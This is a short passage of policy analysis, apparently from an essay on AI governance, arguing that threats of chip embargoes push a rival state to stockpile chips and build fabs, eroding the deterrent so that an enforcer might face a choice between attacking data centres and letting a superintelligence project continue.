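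A threat to cut off supplies also encourages the target to stockpile chips and build its own chip factories. Those factories would take years to build, so the threat should remain useful for some time, but each stockpiled chip reduces what a later embargo can achieve. By the time a government had good evidence that a rival was close to superintelligence, the rival might already have installed the chips it needed. The enforcer would then have to attack the data centres or let the project continue.
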